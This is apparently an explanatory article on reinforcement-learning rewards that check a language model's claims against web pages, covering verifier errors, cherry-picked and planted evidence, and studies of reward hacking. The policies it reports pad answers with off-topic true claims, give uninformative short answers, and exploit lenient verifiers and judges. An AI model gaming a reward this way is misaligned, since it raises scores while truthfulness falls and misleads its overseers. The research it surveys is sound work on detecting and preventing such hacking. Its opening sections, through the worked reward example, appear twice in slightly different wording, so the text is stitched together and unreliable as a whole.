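# Cherry-picked and planted evidence in rewards that check facts against the web

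## How a reward checks claims against web pages

Language models sometimes answer factual questions with false statements, called hallucinations, that read as fluently as true ones. One way to reduce them is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have had the program judge accuracy by retrieving web pages and comparing each answer with them.

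A reward of this kind measures how well an answer agrees with the pages the search returned. That agreement is usually a decent proxy for truth, but a change in which pages are returned can raise the score of a wrong answer. The model in training can cause this by choosing sources that support its answer, and outsiders can cause it by publishing pages. Model-written text can also end up on the web and be returned by the search as apparent confirmation.

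### Why long answers need such a reward

A program can grade a math problem by comparing the answer with an answer key, and it can grade code by running tests. A long factual answer has no such key, because a biography may contain fifty facts in any order, and another with fifty different facts could be just as good. Human checking is slow and expensive. Asking another language model to grade the answer from memory does not help much, because the grader hallucinates too.

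The need became more pressing with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had hallucination rates 10 and 13 percentage points higher than their non-reasoning counterparts. They guess that the rates were higher because reinforcement learning had focused on mathematics and code rather than factuality.

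Earlier work avoided repeated checking by scoring a batch of answers once, pairing better answers with worse ones, and training on the pairs. Online reinforcement learning scores new answers from the current model at every training step, so the check has to be fast. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, considers web-search checking too slow and too expensive for this. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, cut the checking time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, mainly by running parts of the check in parallel, but they needed 32 high-end GPUs for the checking alone.

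### From answer to update

The *policy* is the model being trained, and a *rollout* is one complete attempt at a prompt, including any searches the policy makes. In the two systems whose formulas follow, the policy answers from memory without a search tool, and only the scorer runs searches.

An extraction model splits the answer into *claims*, which are single checkable statements. From "She was born in Lyon in 1871 and studied under Moreau" it should produce three, each with the painter's name in place of "she" so that it makes sense alone. The model leaves out opinions and advice. The extraction prompt in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), by Chen, Asai and colleagues, also requires the model to copy claims exactly, even where they look wrong, and to reduce hedged wording ("may be used for") to the factual association behind it.

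Retrieval comes next. The *evidence pool* is all the pages that a search could return for a claim, and the *evidence set* is the few passages that the verdict rests on. The pool can be the whole indexed web, but in one claim-by-claim setup that Chen, Asai and colleagues tested, the set was only four passages of 256 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Claims from the same answer also tend to share pages. In *EAVer*, a paper on the design of checking systems, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links that claim-by-claim systems fetched for an answer were repeats. One bad page can therefore affect the verdicts on several claims.

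The *verifier*, usually another language model, reads the claim with its evidence set and returns a verdict. A claim is *supported* if the evidence set states or implies it. The claim-checking prompt of Chen, Asai and colleagues has two other verdicts, "contradicted" and "inconclusive". "Inconclusive" is for claims that the passages don't address or that they conflict on. The prompt also includes an instruction to consider whether a link comes from a trustworthy source.

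Verifiers often approve claims they should reject. Zheng and colleagues measured how often various systems mark a claim as supported when the benchmark labels it unsupported. VeriScore, the method on which the Meta team built its reward, did so for 55% of such claims on one benchmark and 50% on another. The lowest rates for any system were 38% and 36%. These figures don't transfer directly to the Meta team's reward, because Zheng and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves and the Meta team used a larger model as its verifier during training, but they are still high enough to matter. A *false acceptance* occurs when a verifier passes a false claim. The verifier may have misread good evidence or correctly read bad evidence, and a better verifier model fixes only the misreading.

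A formula then turns the verdicts into a number, and *group-relative training* turns the number into an update. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several rollouts for the same prompt (four in the Meta work, eight in that of Chen, Asai and colleagues), and each rollout gets an advantage, its own reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

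The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule caps the size of each step, and a penalty discourages drift from the starting model. Many versions, including that of Chen, Asai and colleagues, also divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. Because the advantage is relative to the group, a rollout that happens to draw a lenient evidence set gets a higher advantage and lowers the advantage of the others.

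### Counting supported claims

*Only Say What You Know* (2026), a later paper on long-form factuality, takes two rewards as representative of the reinforcement-learning approach. One is the Meta reward. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which the verifier finds $F$ supported, it is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats reference}]$$

with a flat $-1$ for an answer in the wrong format. The fraction is the share of supported claims, with 1 added below the line so that an answer with no claims does not divide by zero. The logarithm pays for detail, at a diminishing rate. The last term is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to a reference answer from another model, and 0 otherwise; its job is to keep the policy on topic. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count.

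Take an answer with 10 claims, 8 of them supported, which also beats the reference. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$, one of the settings that the Meta team considers reasonable, and a natural logarithm:

$$\frac{8}{11} + 0.01 \times \ln 9 + 0.1 = 0.727 + 0.022 + 0.1 = 0.849$$

(The team's headline model used $\lambda = 0$, which switches the detail term off and gives 0.827.)

The reward can also rise without any change to the answer. If one of the two unsupported claims is false and the search finds a page that asserts it, $F$ rises to 9 and the reward rises by 0.092 to 0.941. That gain is nearly as large as the whole relevance bonus. If the search finds pages for both claims, the reward is 1.033. Deleting both claims would have given the policy 1.011, so it gets slightly more reward when the claims are accepted than when it leaves out what the evidence didn't cover. The gap is small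 and I would not conclude much from it, but a developer would want deletion to get the higher reward.

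## How a reward checks claims against web pages

Language models sometimes answer factual questions with false statements, called hallucinations, that read as fluently as true ones. One way to reduce hallucinations is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores each one, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have had the program check accuracy by retrieving web pages and comparing each answer with them.

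A reward of this kind measures how well an answer agrees with the pages a search returns, which is often a usable stand-in for truth. But a wrong answer can score higher simply because the search returns different pages. The model in training can cause this by choosing sources that support its answer, and outsiders can cause it by publishing pages that do. The search can also return model-written text that appears to confirm the answer.

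### Why long answers need such a reward

A program can check a math answer against an answer key and check code by running tests, but a long factual answer has no answer key. A biography may contain fifty separate facts, and another biography with fifty different facts could be just as good. Human checking is slow and expensive, and asking another language model to grade the answer from memory does not help much because the grader hallucinates too.

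The need became more pressing with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that the hallucination rates of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B were 10 and 13 percentage points higher, respectively, than those of their non-reasoning counterparts. They guess that this happened because reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had neglected factuality.

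Earlier researchers limited the work of checking by doing it only once. They scored a batch of answers, paired better answers with worse ones, and trained the model on the pairs. Online reinforcement learning scores new answers from the current model at every step, so checking has to be fast. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, considers web-search checking too slow and too expensive for online training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, mainly by running the steps in parallel, though the checking alone used 32 high-end GPUs.

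### From answer to update

The *policy* is the model being trained, and a *rollout* is one complete attempt at a prompt, including any searches the policy makes. In the two systems whose formulas follow, the policy has no search tool and answers from memory, and only the scoring step uses search.

In the standard recipe, an extraction model splits the answer into *claims*, each a single checkable statement. For example, "She was born in Lyon in 1871 and studied under Moreau" should yield three claims, each with the painter's name in place of "she" so that it makes sense by itself. The model leaves out opinions and advice. The extraction prompt in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), by Chen, Asai and colleagues, also includes instructions to copy claims exactly, even if they look wrong, and to reduce hedged wording ("may be") to the factual association behind it.

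Next, the checker searches for evidence. All the pages that a search could return for a claim make up the *evidence pool*, and the few passages that the verdict rests on are the *evidence set*. The pool can be the whole indexed web, while the set in one claim-by-claim setup that Chen, Asai and colleagues tested was four passages of up to 256 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). Claims from the same answer also tend to share pages, so one bad page can affect the verdicts on several claims. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *EAVer*, a paper on the design of checking systems, that between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links that claim-by-claim systems fetched for an answer were repeats.

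The *verifier*, usually another language model, reads the claim with its evidence set and returns a verdict. A claim is *supported* if the evidence set states or implies it. The claim-checking prompt of Chen, Asai and colleagues also allows the verdicts "contradicted" and "inconclusive". A claim is inconclusive if the passages don't address it or if they conflict. The prompt also instructs the verifier to consider whether a link comes from a trustworthy source.

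Verifiers tend to approve claims too readily. Zheng and colleagues measured how often various systems mark a claim as supported when the benchmark labels it unsupported. VeriScore, the method on which the Meta team built its reward, did so for 55% of such claims on one benchmark and 50% on another. The lowest rates for any system were 38% and 36%. Zheng and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves, and the Meta team used its own version of VeriScore during training, so these figures don't apply directly to the Meta team's reward, but they are high enough to matter. A *false acceptance* occurs when a verifier passes a false claim. This can happen because the verifier misreads good evidence or because it correctly reads bad evidence, and a better verifier model may fix only the misreading.

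A formula then turns the verdicts into a number, and *group-relative training* turns the number into an update. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several rollouts for the same prompt (four in the Meta work, eight in that of Chen, Asai and colleagues), and each rollout gets an advantage, its own reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

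The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty discourages drift from the starting model. Many versions, including Chen, Asai and colleagues', also divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. Because the advantage is measured relative to the group, a rollout that happens to draw a lenient evidence set gains advantage while the others lose it.

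### Counting supported claims

*Only Say What You Know* (2026), a later paper on long-form factuality, takes two rewards as representative of the reinforcement-learning approach. One is the Meta reward. For an answer with $T$ claims, of which the verifier finds $F$ supported, it is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats reference}]$$

with a flat $-1$ for an answer in the wrong format. The fraction is the share of supported claims, with 1 added below the line so that an answer without claims does not cause a division by zero. The logarithm pays for detail, at a diminishing rate. The last term is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, and 0 otherwise; in practice the base model writes the reference itself and then makes the comparison. This term is there to keep the policy on topic. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set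 how much detail and relevance count.

Take an answer with 10 claims, 8 of them supported, which also beats the reference. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$, a setting that the Meta team considers reasonable, and a natural logarithm:

$$\frac{8}{11} + 0.01 \times \ln 9 + 0.1 = 0.727 + 0.022 + 0.1 = 0.849$$

(The team's headline model used $\lambda = 0$, which switches the detail term off and gives 0.827.)

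The reward can also change when the answer stays the same but the evidence differs. Suppose one of the two unsupported claims is false, and the search finds a page that asserts it. If the verifier accepts the page, $F$ rises to 9 and the reward to 0.941. That gain of 0.092 is nearly as large as the whole relevance bonus. If both claims are false and the verifier accepts a page for each, the reward is 1.033. Leaving both claims out would have earned 1.011, so the reward slightly favors stating the two falsehoods over omitting them.

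The group comparison magnifies the effect. Suppose the other three rollouts for this prompt score 0.849 (the original result), 0.749 (the same claims, but the judge preferred the reference) and 0.565 (six of ten claims supported, and the judge again preferred the reference). The average of all four is 0.776. The rollout with the false acceptance gets an advantage of +0.165 and the original gets +0.073, so the update reinforces the answer supported by the bad page more than twice as strongly as the original.

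Adding true but off-topic claims can also easily raise the score by more than losing the relevance bonus lowers it. Ten such claims would take the example to 18 supported out of 20, which scores 0.887 even if the answer then loses to the reference. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which reran this reward, likewise found that the relevance term contributes little and that an irrelevant true claim raises the score as much as a relevant one.

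### All or nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues wanted a reward with no partial credit to collect. Theirs drops the extraction step. The verifier, a model called Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer $y$ to prompt $x$ beside a set of retrieved passages $C(x,y)$, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if no passage in } C(x,y) \text{ contradicts the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

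The passages come from a cache of web pages that the team filled before training. The team took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and OpenAI models, and kept those whose replies contain checkable facts. For each prompt, it searched Google with a reference answer and saved up to ten pages, dropping any prompt with fewer than three. During training, a keyword-matching method called BM25 picks the eight passages, each up to 512 tokens long, that best match the prompt and the new answer.

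The paper calls the reference a "ground-truth response", but WildChat's replies come from OpenAI models, so the search query was apparently model-written text that nobody had checked. Searching with an answer tends to find pages that agree with it. If the reference is wrong, the cached pages may support the same error, and a correct rollout can score 0.

The verifier's prompt gives full marks to information that the passages don't mention, provided they don't contradict it, so an invented detail that no page discusses doesn't lower the score. *Abstention*, declining to answer for lack of evidence, also earns full marks. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter all-or-nothing score, which gives 1 only if the reference material supports every claim, minus small penalties for garbled or thin answers.

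A bad page therefore affects the two rewards differently. Under the Meta reward, a false claim can earn credit if one page asserts it and no other page addresses it. Under the binary reward, a false claim can pass without any supporting page, as long as the passages that contradict it are not among the top eight. A page that contradicts a true statement can also reduce the binary reward for an otherwise correct answer to 0. When most rewards in a group are 0, a single mistaken 1 has a large effect on training. With one success among eight rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation gives that rollout an advantage of about 2.6, compared with −0.4 for each of the rest.

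### Who supplies the evidence set

The policy can supply the evidence by citing sources. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues trained GopherCite, a DeepMind model that read Google results for a question and wrote an answer with a verbatim quote from one of the pages. A reward model trained on 33,242 human comparisons of such answers scored the result. It received the quote but not the surrounding page, so the policy chose all the evidence used to score its answer.

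The verifier can instead search the live web, as the Meta system does by running Google queries for the claims in each answer. The policy doesn't choose the search results directly, but its wording influences them by shaping the claims that the verifier searches for. The web also changes during training, so the same answer can score differently a week later.

The verifier can also search a stored collection, as with the binary reward's cache. Wang, Yang and colleagues used the search results that come with TriviaQA, an existing set of quiz questions, and withheld those documents from the policy. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a verifier to label claims against a dated copy of Wikipedia, then used the labels to train a reward model that judges truthfulness from its own knowledge. Errors in that copy could persist in the reward model, and there would be no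 page to inspect when it judges a claim.

The designs have different weaknesses. *Cherry-picking* means choosing sources because they favour a claim, so the evidence set misrepresents the pool. A *planted page* is one that somebody put into the pool to change a verdict. An *echo* is a copy or paraphrase of a claim that adds no independent evidence, and language models can produce echoes in bulk.

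| Source of the evidence set | Cherry-picking by the policy | Planted pages | Echoes and model-written text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy cites | Direct: the policy picks the passage | Count if the policy finds and cites them | Count if the policy finds and cites them |
| Verifier searches the live web | Indirect: wording steers the search | Can arrive at any time, even during training | Can arrive at any time, including copies of the policy's own published output |
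| Verifier searches a stored collection | Indirect, and only among stored passages | Only if already there when the collection was saved | Only if already there when the collection was saved |

Real systems can mix these designs. For example, a policy with a search tool might cite some pages, and a verifier might then add others from its own search. The policy can still cherry-pick the pages it cites, and pages planted during training can still turn up in the verifier's search.

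### Use in commercial training

There is little evidence that laboratories use such rewards to train their products. The Meta paper reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and Wang, Yang and colleagues, some of them at Xiaomi, trained that company's MiMo-7B, but neither paper describes how a product was developed. xAI says that post-training for its Grok 4.1 model focused on reducing factual hallucinations on information-seeking prompts, but does not specify the reward. OODA Loop's *Grok 4.1* reproduces a passage about the model that mentions "frontier agentic reasoning models" as reward models. Such models could in principle search the web, but the passage links them to style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, and mentions neither factuality nor search. Companies disclose little about their rewards, so the lack of a description is weak evidence that they don't use this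 kind.

### Supported and true

Even a verifier that reads every page correctly can show only that the evidence set supports the claim. Menick and colleagues wrote in 2022 that "not all claims supported by evidence are true". They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, with a version of GopherCite that wrote sixteen answers to each question and kept the one its reward model scored highest. When human raters saw each answer's supporting quote, they judged 59.3% of the answers both plausible and supported. When they instead saw TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged 22.2% of the same answers both truthful and informative. The questions are adversarial, so the gap is probably much smaller on ordinary ones.

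When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, with a quote about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters accepted both answers as supported. Menick and colleagues point out that the task is partly at fault, because the model has nothing to quote for the true answer if no page denies that Red Bull makes wings grow. Debunking articles do exist for the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, and the model's answer on that topic was both supported and true.

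True claims can also fail the check. The public record shows that no US President was ever an AI researcher, but there may be no page that says so, and a reward that requires support would give the claim a lower score.

Recent papers use terms that blur the distinction between false claims and unsupported ones. The "hallucination rate" in the Meta paper is the share of claims that a verifier did not find supported, so its reported fall of 23.1 percentage points is a fall in unsupported claims. VeriScore measured this by checking claims against Google results, much as the training reward had done.

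Menick and colleagues argue that restricting the search to trusted sites would not solve the problem, because even Wikipedia contains errors and biases, and no approved list would cover every claim of interest. GopherCite used Google results from any site, with no safeguard against unreliable pages.

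## How training exploits the verifier's errors

A verifier can judge most of a model's ordinary output correctly and still fail as a training target. Its measured accuracy is an average over a test set of claims, usually from models that weren't trained against it. Training shifts the policy toward the claims that the verifier passes most often. If the verifier is lenient about one sort of claim, the policy tends to write more of that sort, and the measured accuracy no longer applies. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the reward rises while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. This can happen even when the policy has no information about the verifier, because some rollouts contain more of the leniently judged claims by chance and get a higher advantage.

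### The expected reward for a kind of claim

Suppose that claims of some kind are true with probability $p$. The verifier passes a false one with probability $a$ (false acceptance) and fails a true one with probability $b$ (*false rejection*). If a claim earns 1 when it passes and 0 when it fails, its expected reward is

$$E = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

The first term comes from true claims that pass and the second from false claims that pass. For example, kind A might be claims about dates in the careers of well-known politicians, and kind B might be claims about awards that small companies have supposedly won, where the company's own website is often the only page on the subject.

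| | True ($p$) | False acceptance ($a$) | False rejection ($b$) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.645 |
| Kind B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

A policy that moves from writing only kind A to writing only kind B raises its reward from 0.645 to 0.90, while the share of its claims that are true falls from 70% to 20%.

An accuracy test before training could easily miss the problem. This verifier gives the right verdict on 91.5% of kind A claims and 26% of kind B claims. If the starting policy writes 95% kind A and 5% kind B, the verifier's measured accuracy is about 88%. Once the policy writes only kind B, that accuracy falls to 26%.

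Rearranging the formula shows which errors matter most:

$$E = a + p(1-a-b)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every kind of claim and add up to less than 1, errors shrink the difference in reward between kinds, but the truer kind still earns more. A less true kind can earn more only if the error rates differ between kinds. For kind B, $a + b = 1$, so $p$ drops out of the formula, and these claims earn 0.90 whether all of them are true or none are.

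With the other numbers unchanged, kind B overtakes kind A once its false acceptance rate passes about 58%. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, VeriScore accepted 50% to 55% of unsupported claims on average, so the rate for some type of claim is probably above 58%. A verifier that accepts so many unsupported claims would probably also accept more false claims of kind A, which raises the rate kind B needs to overtake it. The example is still a worst case, because a question about a politician limits how far the answer can drift toward company awards, and the penalty for departing from the starting model slows the drift.

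### What happened with ordinary search results

A policy can drift off topic even when the verifier makes no mistakes. In an early experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta asked their policy "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The reward at that point favored supported facts on any subject, and the policy exploited this gap.

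The Meta team also found that a policy rewarded only for accuracy learned to write much shorter answers. An answer with one fact, if correct, gets the same precision (the share of claims that the verifier finds supported) as an answer with fifty correct facts, and is much easier to produce. The team's comparison of reward designs shows a different problem. All rows are averages over six benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

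| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, heavy weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims, so brevity can't explain the fall in win rate. The team attributes the fall to facts that were less relevant to the question. Adding the detail term improved precision and the supported count but made the answers even worse, because the policy padded them with true but irrelevant general statements. The relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%. Part of that recovery may come from the policy learning what language-model judges rate highly,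 since the term is based on a comparison by such a judge. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that the term contributed little.

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared a claim-counting reward with their all-or-nothing reward, using Qwen3-8B for both. They measured general answer quality with AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with a reference model's.

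| Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Claim-counting reward | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Both rewards reduced hallucination, but the claim-counting reward lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, compared with 0.8 for the binary reward. The policy trained on claim counts tended to make broad statements that were trivially true. Under the binary reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so the policy mostly dropped incorrect ones. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

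The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to the Meta design. The paper describes the rival reward as VeriScore and doesn't mention the relevance term that the Meta team added to address this problem. The team also had a rule to stop training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. AlpacaEval fell by 23% under the claim-counting reward, so either the rule did not cover that run or most of the fall came between two checks.

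The binary reward also has a loophole, because a very short answer contradicts nothing and gets the full reward. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model (a coefficient of 0.001), the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers. Tripling the coefficient stopped this. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table was trained with the weaker penalty and didn't collapse, while the 4-billion-parameter model was trained with the stronger one. So the failure probably occurred in the smaller model, and the safe coefficient seems to depend on the model.

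Chen, Asai and colleagues also tested what made their reward work. Turning the claim count into a pass or fail at 50% still hurt answer quality, so a binary score alone is not enough. A 0-to-10 rating by the same verifier also failed, because the policy learned which writing styles the verifier overrated. The researchers conclude that the reward has to judge the whole answer and give no partial credit.

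An independent rerun found much smaller gains. *Only Say What You Know* trained Qwen3-8B with both rewards and measured precision of 60.2% before training, 60.3% with the claim-counting reward and 62.7% with the binary one. For Llama-3.1-8B, precision hardly changed under either reward, while the score for how many supported facts an answer contains rose from 67.7 to about 81. The rerun doesn't refute the original results, because it used different training questions and a stronger evaluator model, GPT-5, and was meant to promote a competing method. But it suggests that the size of the improvement depends a lot on who trains the model and which model grades it.

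### When no page addresses the claim

For many claims the search finds nothing relevant, and the reward has to either pass or fail them anyway. A rule that requires support will reject the true claims among them, while a rule that penalizes only contradiction will accept the false ones. On an obscure subject that few pages cover, the first rule might have a false acceptance rate of $a = 0.05$ and a false rejection rate of $b = 0.8$, and the second might have $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.02$.

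| Claims about an obscure subject | Reward if support is required | Reward if only contradiction counts |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (90% true) | 0.185 | 0.977 |
| Mostly invented (10% true) | 0.065 | 0.953 |

Under the support rule, careful claims about the obscure subject earn far less reward than claims of kind A, so the policy gets more reward by avoiding the subject. That may be part of what happened with Leon Wildes, since the web has many more pages about immigration law than about one attorney's career. Under the contradiction rule, invented claims receive almost no penalty.

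Chen, Asai and colleagues chose the contradiction rule partly because a failed search does less harm under it. If every retrieved page is irrelevant, no rollout contradicts the evidence, all of them get the same reward, and the policy doesn't change. Their reward also gives an answer at most 1 however many claims it makes, so the policy gains nothing by adding invented claims. But the reward does little to remove the invented claims that the starting model already produces. When the team instead rewarded the percentage of claims that no page contradicted, the policy raised its score by adding safe statements that were less relevant.

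The team discarded prompts with fewer than three pages, which avoids some of these cases but also means that the policy isn't trained on poorly documented subjects. Its abstentions on PopQA suggest that some caution carries over to new questions, but they don't show how it behaves when the web has almost nothing on a subject.

### Training against an exact measure of the truth

In all of these experiments, language models did much of the grading, and nobody could compute the true score of a long answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task unrelated to web facts. The task concerns authorization policies, which are ordered lists of rules that determine whether a software agent may take an action (not to be confused with the policy in training). Each case has ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role.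 Only 124,416 combinations exist, so a program can check them all and list every minimal set of features that settles a decision.

The model explains a decision and cites the features behind it. The program computes precision, the share of cited features that appear in some minimal set, and recall, the share of a minimal set that the model cited, using whichever set gives the highest share. The true reward is the harmonic mean of the two, minus penalties for excess length or for stating the wrong decision. The researchers degraded this exact verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each version. The exact verifier also scored every rollout during training. The model started at a true score of 0.731.

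| Verifier used in training | Its fault | True score after training (one or two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores superfluous features | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores superfluous features | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons given | 0.714 |
| Random noise, 5% | Misreads whether the model cited a feature | 0.821 |
| Random noise, 15% | The same, more often | 0.678, 0.648 |
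| Random noise, 30% | The same, more often still | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Reads citations imperfectly | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. In the first run, its score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The policy achieved this by padding its explanations with unneeded features. The number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One late explanation cited eight features when three were enough to settle the decision. If those three form the only minimal set, recall is 1, precision is 3/8 and the true score is about 0.55, but the sufficiency verifier still gives a full score. The immigration-law answer was padded in much the same way.

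With the outcome-only verifier, the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Almost every rollout stated the right decision, so all rollouts in a group scored 1 and every advantage was zero. The verifier with outdated rules scored explanations more than 0.3 too low but did no measurable harm, because group-relative training mainly uses how the rollouts in a group rank, and the missing rule left that ranking mostly intact.

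The paper calls a verifier *optimistic* if it scores explanations above their true reward on average and *pessimistic* if it scores them below. The noisy verifiers were pessimistic, and the one with 30% noise left the policy about as badly off as the sufficiency verifier did. So the paper's case against optimism rests on damage relative to how badly a verifier ranks answers. The researchers measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They defined damage as the true score lost compared with exact training, and fitted

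$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of steps in which the rollouts' rewards differed at all. The slope $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, a ratio of 2.3 with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 7.3. Their explanation is that an optimistic verifier pays for a bad behavior that the policy can learn, whereas a pessimistic one mostly wastes the signal from good behavior.

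The fit covers thirteen runs, and the researchers measured its selection errors only after those runs had finished, so it describes the results rather than predicting them. Arunkumar and colleagues then repeated the work on a second implementation, where the sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten runs, by more than two standard errors in seven. The damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and several attempts to explain the difference failed. The ratio between the slopes was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly solid, but its size is still uncertain, and nobody has tested either on web fact-checking.

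### Rubric rewards and a panel of judges

Rubric rewards are closer to claim checking. A verifier reads an answer and marks each weighted criterion in a list as met or not. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubric rewards on medical and science questions. They used a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regrade the answers.

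Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. It wrongly gave credit on 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, and wrongly refused it on 6.8% and 4.4%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria for which the policy had just gained credit were rejected by all three judges.

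| New credits that all three judges rejected | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier, start to end of training | 39% to 65% | 63% to 75% |
| Strong verifier, range during training | 15–21% | 19–28% |

The high starting values are weaker evidence of exploitation than the rise. Borderline criteria flip between met and unmet more often than clear ones, so new credits would probably contain more errors than the average verdict even if the policy exploited nothing. The rise was about the same for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the weakly supervised policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strongly supervised policy kept its gain.

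In 36% of its mistakes, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a loose match, such as text on the right topic that made a different point. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting answers into single claims should reduce the partial matches, but the verifier can still mistake a page on the right topic for support.

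A stronger verifier also did not make up for what the rubric left out. After medical training with the strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 and factual correctness fell by 0.85. In the rubrics the team analyzed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content. Language models made all these judgments, although the panel members agreed with human experts about as well as experts tend to agree with each other.

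Other groups have begun to measure the same gap routinely. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) regrades the policy's answers with a stronger judge every 20 steps and tracks the share of criteria that only the training judge passes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a verifier to study how they lead to reward hacking.

### Which error to prefer

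Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers who have to choose between the two errors to tolerate more false rejections in order to get fewer false acceptances. The rubric study is consistent with this but can't settle it, because its measure counts only wrongly awarded credit, and the weak verifier was worse on both kinds of error. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who added random errors to the grading of school math problems and found that false rejections did more damage than false acceptances.

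The two findings are compatible if the math errors were random, because random false acceptances don't favor any particular bad behavior that the policy could learn. A web verifier's false acceptances are probably uneven, since they depend on which subjects have careless or one-sided pages, and the policy can learn to write about those subjects. The case for preferring false rejection therefore seems stronger for web-checked rewards than the math result suggests.

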